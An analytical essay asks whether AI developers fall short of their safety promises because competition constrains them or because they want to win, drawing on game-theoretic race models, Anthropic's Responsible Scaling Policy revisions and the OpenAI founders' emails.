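# Competitive constraint or true preference: why AI developers fall short on safety

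## What the dispute is about and why conduct alone does not settle it

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Leaders of several of these companies have warned that such models could cause a catastrophe, and the companies have publicly promised to take precautions. When a company falls short of its promises, it tends to cite its competitors as the reason, which critics call an excuse.

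Both sides of the dispute appear in a case from February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has long been known for caution, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the revised policy keeps the promise of delay in force "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model if it is level with its rivals. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blamed the companies: "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

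A safety shortfall is a gap between the precautions a developer takes and those it has promised or has said the risk calls for. The standard is the developer's own statements, so an observer can identify a shortfall without deciding how dangerous AI really is. But a company that promised little and warned of nothing can hardly fall short by this standard, however careless it is. A company also does not close the gap by rewriting its promise if it still describes the risk the same way.

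Competitive constraint means that a developer would take more care but cannot do so alone without losing ground to rivals. True preference means that a developer would rather win than see all developers take care, so it would cut safety even if rivals held back. Tegmark's charge does not fit neatly under either explanation. He also said that the labs "succumb to the incentives", granting that the pressure is real while holding the companies responsible. Developers often add the replacement argument that refraining is pointless because someone else will do the same thing, perhaps worse. This is a claim about what restraint would achieve, so a developer could make it truthfully whatever its preferences.

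### What a choice reveals

Critics who infer motive from conduct rely on the idea that people's choices show what they prefer, which economists call revealed preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon this idea. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer who doesn't know what the chooser believed can't infer the preference from the choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. Her choice shows only how she ranked the options she believed she had, so anyone who concluded from it that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later choices badly.

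When several parties act at once, the belief that matters most is what each expects the others to do. The economist Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used a game in which two players each protect themselves and end up with a result that both like less than cooperation. Their conduct does not show that they would have preferred to cooperate. In a political example from *Private and Public Preferences*, someone who joins a riot shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may simply think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Hausman allowed that choices reveal preferences without much difficulty once an observer knows the beliefs behind them. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, disagrees even with this, because a mistake or a rush of emotion can make people act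 against what they want. The gap between preferences and conduct is presumably greater in a large company.

### Two developers that behave alike

Suppose a developer faces one rival, and each must choose between taking care and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how two different developers might value each of the four possible outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes they prefer.

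| Outcome | Constrained developer | Ambitious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 4 | 3 |
| Only it races | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only it takes care | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will take care. For the constrained developer, taking care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so taking care is better only when *p* is greater than 1/2. For the ambitious developer, taking care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so this developer never takes care.

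Whenever *p* is below 1/2, the two developers do the same thing, so an outsider who watches a company race cannot tell whether it is ambitious or is constrained and thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be careful. Worse, two constrained developers who distrust each other will both race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its distrust was right.

The threshold depends on how much the developer loses by being the only careful one, relative to how much it gains by matching a careful rival instead of racing alone. In the table both are one point, so the threshold is 1/2. If the constrained developer thought falling behind would ruin it and so valued lone care at −7 instead of 1, it would take care only when *p* exceeded 9/10. A company can therefore sincerely prefer joint care and still race against a rival it considers fairly trustworthy.

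Additional rivals make this harder. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) drew the distinction between the two situations. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) sets out a many-player version, in which cooperating is the best reply only if all the other players cooperate. If the constrained developer in the table has four rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, the developer must think each rival about 84% likely to take care for the chance that all four do so to reach one half.

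When both sides have the constrained developer's ranking, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each side likes joint care best and races only if it expects the other to race. The standard illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt, which *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) retells. Hunters who surround a stag together will eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the stag escapes through the gap. Each hunter therefore holds his place only as long as he trusts the rest to hold theirs. When both sides have the ambitious developer's ranking, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint care to a joint race.

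The table shows two motives for racing. The first is fear of losing, which is the gap between the bottom two rows, because a developer whose rival is going to race does better by racing too. The second is the desire to win, which is the ambitious developer's extra point for racing while the rival holds back. Both columns include the fear, and they differ only in the desire to win. Evidence that a company's executives feared a competitor is easy to find, but it does little to show that they were merely constrained, because ambitious executives would be afraid too.

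A company that says it would slow AI development if its competitors did, and continues only because they will not, is describing an assurance game. The press often calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which implies that the company would keep racing even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. No developer says that about itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" and accepted that no company could slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called pacing "in everyone's interest".

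The developers' version may be false. Support for a joint slowdown does not prove it, since the ambitious developer also ranks joint care (3) above a joint race (2) and so has reason to sign a call for one. The two kinds of developer differ in what they would do after their rivals had slowed down. The game theorist Ken Binmore defines a player's payoffs by this kind of choice, namely what the player would do on learning the other's move in advance. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that players in the actual game never face such a choice, and that observers see only the outcome the players reach. Similarly, as long as every AI company is racing, none has occasion to show how it would treat a rival that held back.

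### How large the developer thinks the risk is

Besides the developer's motives and its beliefs about rivals, its estimate of the danger is also unknown. The table does not show this estimate separately, because each value already includes some view of the risk. Suppose instead that the ambitious developer's numbers are what the outcomes are worth if nothing goes wrong. Suppose also that joint care is safe, but that racing by either side brings, with probability *r*, a catastrophe that leaves the developer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *r*) and joint care is still worth 3, so joint care is better once *r* passes 1/4. At a risk of 30%, the four values, in the order of the table, are 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. The ambitious developer now has the same ranking as the constrained one, although it wants to win as much as before, and it would take care if it thought its rival more than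 about 78% likely to do so.

A low enough estimate of risk has the opposite effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which unsafe play earns more in every round, whatever the other side does. If nothing goes wrong, two players who are always unsafe each earn 2 per round, while two who are always safe each earn 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it poses no dilemma because both sides get what they want by racing. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk for the player. Over the whole race, two safe players earn 59 for every 68 that two unsafe players would earn without that risk, so joint safety is the better outcome only if the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The exact figure is specific to this model and is little guide to real companies. Still, two equally ambitious developers may well be playing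 different games if one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 30%. A low estimate of risk can make a company careless in a way that neither competitive constraint nor a wish to beat its rivals explains.

Writers on rivalry between states disagree over the same point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of those who want their country to reach artificial general intelligence first, and argues that racing is not in a country's own interest once the risks are counted. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a "trust dilemma" (another name for the assurance game). Both arguments concern how the players should rank the outcomes given the danger, but how the players behave will depend on how much danger they believe there is. A government or company that thinks the warnings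 are overblown will not believe it is in a trust dilemma.

### Why the answer matters

If constraint is the cause of safety shortfalls, the remedy is coordination. Constrained developers already want the careful outcome but lack confidence in one another. Anything that raises *p* above the threshold will therefore work, and no one has to be punished. Examples are inspections that let each company see what the others are doing and promises that take effect only when all have made them.

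None of this changes the ambitious developer's choice. Racing is still one point better when *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, because a rival's restraint also gives the developer a chance to get ahead. An agreement with such a company needs enforcement against an unwilling party. In the table, any penalty for racing worth more than one point is enough, because the payoff from racing alone then falls below 3 and the payoff from racing together falls below 1. *Assuring Cooperation* traces this solution to Thomas Hobbes, whose sovereign makes cooperation rational by threatening those who defect. It adds that people fear an authority only if they expect enough others to fear it, so in practice the enforcer must first solve its own assurance problem.

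The diagnosis matters even though enforcement would work on constrained developers as well. Enforcement requires one or more governments willing and able to impose it, and that may take longer than an agreement among companies that all want to keep it. But relying on trust when one company is ambitious is more dangerous than enforcing where trust would have worked. The ambitious company then races ahead while the others hold back, which is its preferred outcome and the worst one for the careful companies.

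The answer may also differ between companies. A constrained developer will race if it knows it faces an ambitious one, and both explanations will then be true in the same industry. A single company that wants to win could be enough to keep all the others racing.

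## The case that competition forces developers to cut safety

Anthropic published the fullest version of this view in 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its safety policy. The original policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into "AI Safety Levels" by how much harm they could do and listed the precautions required at each level. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model reached a level before the precautions for it were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

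Anthropic also said in a 2023 footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, since that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

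The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, many readers took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

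### What Anthropic withdrew in 2026, and why

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. It has dropped its promise to pause, and security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which the old policy required at higher danger levels, is now a recommendation. As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in force, such as the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons.

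Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes this remark, and reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

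In the post that launched the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation in which competition is less prominent. It said that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so a model could approach a threshold and no one could show that it had crossed it. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the strictest precautions were very hard for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

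Difficulty alone doesn't justify the change. Under the old policy, a company that could not meet a requirement would have stopped until it could. Stopping is unacceptable because the company believes its rivals would not stop too, so the explanation depends on competition.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also put the third of its safety levels into practice on its own, "at reasonable costs" according to its launch post. The company was therefore predicting that competition would make the next precautions impractical, not describing one that competition had already made impractical. That is a legitimate reason to change a policy, but outsiders have to take the prediction on trust.

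### What the appendix on competitors still requires

Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it has promised to take certain precautions if rivals take them too. An appendix to the policy describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
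| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

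The table omits the situation most people mean by a race, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. This case is common because the commitment in the second row depends on "every" competitor, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it, as in an assurance game with many players.

Suppose every developer adopted the commitment in the second row. If all of them were already careful, each would have to stay careful. But if none of them were, no one would be in breach, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others. Commitments of this kind can keep an industry careful, but they can't make it careful unless some developer becomes careful first.

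Anthropic did set conditions on using rivals as a justification. When it relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but still allow it to do so.

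The three situations are unchanged in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest version on 2 December. Two of the intervening changes affect them. In April, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, and a rival could hardly rely on it, since any company is free to pause.

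The definition of "highly capable", on which the first two rows depend, also changed. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the test was whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI progress had sped up dramatically for reasons that probably included automated research. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. Under this definition, AI could do a great deal of Anthropic's research before the commitments on competitors applied.

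### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind used looser language in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

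Under OpenAI's clause, as under Anthropic's 2024 exception, the company begins with strong safeguards and may weaken them if a rival is careless. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has now reversed the order. It begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The order matters mainly because companies often can't see each other's precautions. If neither company can prove anything about its rivals, OpenAI has to keep its strong safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to strengthen its weaker ones.

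### How a race lowers safety

The theory behind these clauses is that precautions take time, staff and computing power that a developer could have spent on a better model. Customers, investors and researchers tend to favour the company with the best model, so a developer that spends more on precautions than its rivals will lose all three. It then has less money for the next model and falls further behind. If a careless rival releases its models anyway, the extra precautions may not even have made the world safer.

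Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this into the now-standard model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and some maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Since precautions slow a team down, the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

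If a team wins with a safe AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a team minds another team winning. A disaster gives every team 0. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers cutting a little. It would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now has a less safe AI, which costs it 1/*n* for each unit of safety it gives up. In return, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* per unit. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *es*. The team is content to stay where it is when the cost equals the gain:

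1/*n* = *es*/*μ*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the result when *μ* = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the least capable to the most capable.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

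The chance of disaster is one minus the figure shown, so five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of destroying everything. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting its precautions. This is the result people usually take from the model.

The top row shows that without enmity there is no danger, however many teams compete. So even the standard model of a race produces a disaster only when teams have a fairly specific preference. The formula gives less than full safety only when *e* is greater than *μ*/*n*, which is exactly when a team would gain by cutting its precautions even if all the others took full ones. In this version of the model, therefore, the teams that cause the danger act from true preference rather than constraint.

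Fear of a careless rival does not produce the danger by itself either. Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1, and one has no enmity and expects the other to choose a safety level of 0.3. It will accept some risk to keep the careless team from winning, but it gains nothing by winning with an AI as dangerous as its rival's. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.63. If the other team also has no enmity, it will respond with a still higher level, and the two will push each other up to full precautions. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than any rival it adjusts to fits a team of this kind, if OpenAI keeps it.

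The constraint view has more support when teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show that each team then chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and an enmity of only 0.01, the winner's average safety level is about 0.66, which means a 34% chance of disaster. Yet almost all of these teams would take full precautions if they expected their rival to do the same. The only exceptions are teams with a capability below 0.01, which happens 1% of the time.

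The danger spreads upwards from that 1%. The weakest teams have almost no chance of winning if they are careful, so they cut their precautions. Slightly stronger teams must then cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest. As the developers' defenders say, nearly every team is careless only because of what it expects other teams to do. Teams must still have some preference for winning, but it can be so slight that finding it in a company would do little to explain the company's behaviour.

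Enmity, or how much a team minds losing, may come from wanting the money and the glory, or from thinking the winner would abuse its power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason of the second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The model treats both motives alike, and both make a team cut safety, so a company that distrusts its rivals on principle could be as dangerous as one that only wants to beat them.

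The model has one winner and one prize, whereas AI companies release one system after another and share the market. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A filter that can be added while training continues delays a team less than the model implies, and a pause probably delays it more.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have long argued that competition can make ordinary businesses behave badly. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that competition spreads five practices that people tend to blame on greed: child labour, bribery, excessive executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. If one factory lowers its costs by employing children, a competitor that refuses to do so has higher costs and may go out of business, whatever its owner thinks of child labour. An importer who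 bribes customs officials to reduce his duties can likewise undercut an honest one.

Shleifer argued from examples rather than a statistical test, and he did not conclude that competition is bad for ethics overall. Competition also makes societies richer, and he thought richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct. But that greater wealth can't prevent harm that comes before it, as a catastrophe might.

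Bennett and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* using 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 private facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a facility can keep customers by illegally passing cars that pollute too much. Price restrictions made it difficult to compete by charging less, which left leniency as one of the few ways to attract business. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which suggests that the pressure came from drivers' ability to go elsewhere. New facilities used leniency to enter the market.

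AI companies face something similar when a safeguard annoys their customers. In an October 2026 post on X defending Anthropic's record, Amodei wrote that the company's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals sometimes used this as a selling point against it (reported in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*, The Next Web). The customer who wants fewer refusals resembles the driver who wants a pass, although most of the biologists presumably have harmless reasons.

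The comparison between AI companies and emissions-testing garages has limits. A handful of AI companies with enormous resources have more freedom than thousands of garages, and they can lobby for rules that would bind them all. Other differences between crowded and uncrowded areas may also explain part of the association between competition and leniency in the emissions data. Most importantly, the study found that garages facing more competition cheated more, but it didn't establish whether their owners were reluctant to cheat. An owner who was happy to break the law would also do so more often when there was more money in it. The evidence makes it very plausible that competitive pressure lowers safety in AI, but it can't show that developers would be careful without that pressure.

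### Why a cautious company would stay at the frontier

If competition punishes care, it is not obvious why a company that worries about catastrophe should compete at all. Anthropic's answer is the "race to the top". Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic has tried to make safety something AI companies compete on. By building carefully and still succeeding, Anthropic would put pressure on the others to do the same.

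Amodei's best example of how this works is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He also rejects a common misreading of the phrase, that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

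There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such policies, and add that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So rivals will copy a written policy and some moderately priced safeguards, but no comparable case shows that they would copy a long delay. Practices spread most easily in this way when they impress recruits and do little harm to the product. The precautions at issue in 2026 were expensive, and some of them, such as better protection against theft, are hard for customers to notice.

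The strategy also requires the company to build the dangerous technology well. In the post on X, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. A month later he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A company with the best model gives its rivals a target and their investors a reason to fund their efforts to catch up. Amodei thinks that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy.

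The standard model offers some support for wanting a lead. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. The runner-up could overtake it only by being so careless that it would rather lose. Amodei says that Anthropic has used its lead in this way. According to Constantin, he wrote that the company had its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at cyberattacks, in February 2026 and delayed their general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He estimated that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

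But the model takes each team's capability as given, so it leaves out the effect Amodei concedes. If a leader's progress makes its rivals move faster, part of the lead disappears, and everyone reaches the dangerous stage sooner with less safety research done.

The argument also implies that falling behind harms safety as well as business, since a company that loses its place can no longer influence the others. Any precaution that takes a lot of time then appears to make the world less safe, and a company that accepts this reasoning without a limit will never take such precautions. Anthropic's old policy set a limit by naming conditions under which the company would stop regardless of its competitive position. Amodei still gives a general limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what would convince the company of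 this.

### Whether the old promise constrained anyone

Critics can reply that a promise to pause was never a constraint if the company drops it under pressure. Such a promise is meant to bind the company when pausing would hurt it, so a promise that lasts only until then is worth very little.

Anthropic's safety policy does seem to have influenced what the company did. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological content to comply with its own rules, and it brought the third safety level into force in May 2025. The version of the policy then in effect was demanding on paper. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, even temporary ones, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete it, depending on which safeguards were missing. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough. This is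 the company's account of its own motives, and it might have built the filters anyway. Still, a rule that makes a company take moderate precautions does constrain it, even if the company would have broken the rule had compliance become too burdensome.

The objection is much stronger against the promise to pause. In 2023 Anthropic foresaw that rivals might be dangerous too and said that this would be no excuse. It gave up that position in stages, first through the wider exception of 2024 and then in the new policy, before the feared situation had arrived. The governance commitments of version 3.0 also omit the promise to keep enough money for a pause. Anthropic can't have learned from experience that pausing would be ruinous, because it withdrew the promise without ever trying a pause.

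Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic was right to drop the promise because the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. Keeping the promise and later using the exception would have tempted it to play down how much danger its models added. They think it was better to drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their defence depends on that expectation, because if Anthropic would have paused, dropping the promise gave up a restraint that worked. They also note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act.

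The constraint view also faces a difficulty from its own theory. In a two-player assurance game, one player can solve the problem by making a promise that the other believes. If Anthropic's rivals were as reluctant to race as Anthropic says it is, keeping its promise was a good way to get them to hold back too, and withdrawing it gave them a reason to race.

The constraint view explains the withdrawal only if Anthropic thought at least one important rival would not believe its promise or would not respond to it. That may well be true, given that Anthropic has several competitors, some of them in China. But then Anthropic's defence depends on its judgment of other companies' motives, and it knows little more about those than outsiders know about Anthropic's.

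## The case that developers cut safety because they want to win

Critics accept that competition among AI companies is fierce, but they deny that it excuses the companies. They argue that the people who complain about the race started it and would gain most from winning it.

1. The founders of the frontier developers chose to enter the race, and their companies could still leave it.
2. By entering, raising money and releasing products, the companies created much of the pressure they now cite.
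3. The winner can expect enormous rewards in money and power.
4. Over many years, the companies' conduct fits a wish to win better than it fits their stated goal of making AI safe.
5. Therefore the companies probably cut safety because they want to win, and would do so even if their rivals held back.

People can choose to enter a race, profit from it and still find later that they can't stop alone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

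### How the companies entered

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. A year later, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google to build powerful AI first. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every lab to pause its most powerful training runs for six months.

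All three companies grew out of distrust of an existing developer, and each gave the existing developers another competitor. Some critics add that Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field at OpenAI, where they led the scaling of the GPT models. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody knows how soon other researchers would have done the same. Meta, by contrast, did not enter AI to make it safe, so critics can call it careless but can hardly accuse it of betraying its founding purpose.

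The developers reply that they entered the field to do good. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has written that the company began with an "explicitly altruistic intent", while warning readers that he works there. But entering the field does not by itself show a developer's motive, since someone who expects a dangerous technology to arrive anyway may enter to make it safer, and someone who expects it to be lucrative will enter for the money.

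The fact that the companies could leave the race is only weak evidence that they stay because they want to win, since a constrained company could also stop but thinks it would lose too much by stopping alone. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers describe a race they can't safely slow on their own, and ask governments and others to impose restraint on everyone.

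### Whether a self-made constraint still binds

Tegmark blames the companies for the race because they did not push to make their voluntary promises legally binding. A law would have applied to every company, so a careful company would not have had to trust the others. On this view, companies that kept such a law from passing cannot claim that the race was forced on them.

The companies can answer that none of them could pass a law, and that a US law would not have bound Chinese developers. They also responded differently to particular bills. Amodei, for instance, says Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when doing so was politically risky. Tegmark's charge is therefore strong against the industry as a whole but harder to prove against any one company.

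Even if the charge is entirely fair, companies that created a constraint are just as limited by it as they would be if someone else had. A household that borrowed recklessly still has to make this month's payment. In the two-developer game, the constrained developer's choice depends on how likely its rival is to take care and on what it would lose by being the only careful one, not on who caused the situation. The second premise can therefore make a company more blameworthy without showing that it wants to race today.

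How a company became constrained can still be evidence of what it wanted earlier. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints against Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises. One was that the company had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. A company with bills that large needs the revenue that a leading model brings, so pausing alone could ruin it. A developer that expects to be ruined if it alone is careful will race even against a rival it largely trusts, and a company that signs such contracts puts itself in that position.

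One would expect a developer that hoped developers would be careful together to avoid such computing deals, or at least to keep a way out of them, as Anthropic once promised to do. Amodei replied to Calvin that the deals were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. That is a fair reply to the accusation of hypocrisy, but it doesn't explain why a company that feared a race made itself so dependent on doing well in one. The race-to-the-top strategy offers an explanation, since staying at the frontier is expensive.

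The companies did not contribute equally to the competitive pressure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success pushed Google to release a competing chatbot within months. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. If so, Anthropic held back when it might have started the chatbot race, though it joined in 2023.

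### Money, control and the OpenAI papers

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shows how large the rewards can be. It raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei says that wealth was never the plan. He told Kahn (2025) that when the founders started Anthropic, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". The size of the prize is weak evidence of motive in any case, because a company with $1.5 trillion at stake has more to gain by winning but also more to lose by falling behind. That strengthens both the preference explanation and the constraint explanation.

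Private papers are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. Musk accused Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the non-profit he had helped fund when they created a for-profit company in 2019. The papers include emails between the founders and entries from Brockman's diary.

Altman was worried about Google developing AI first before OpenAI even existed. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman made this replacement argument before OpenAI had any investors or revenue to protect, so the company did not invent it later as an excuse. He also wrote that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", but his main response to the danger was to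 try to build AI before Google did, and he did not suggest seeking an agreement with Google.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and were fighting over who would control a for-profit company. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that "absolute control is extremely important to you", although he had said that he did not want it. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might use AI to create a dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk the power to do the same. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

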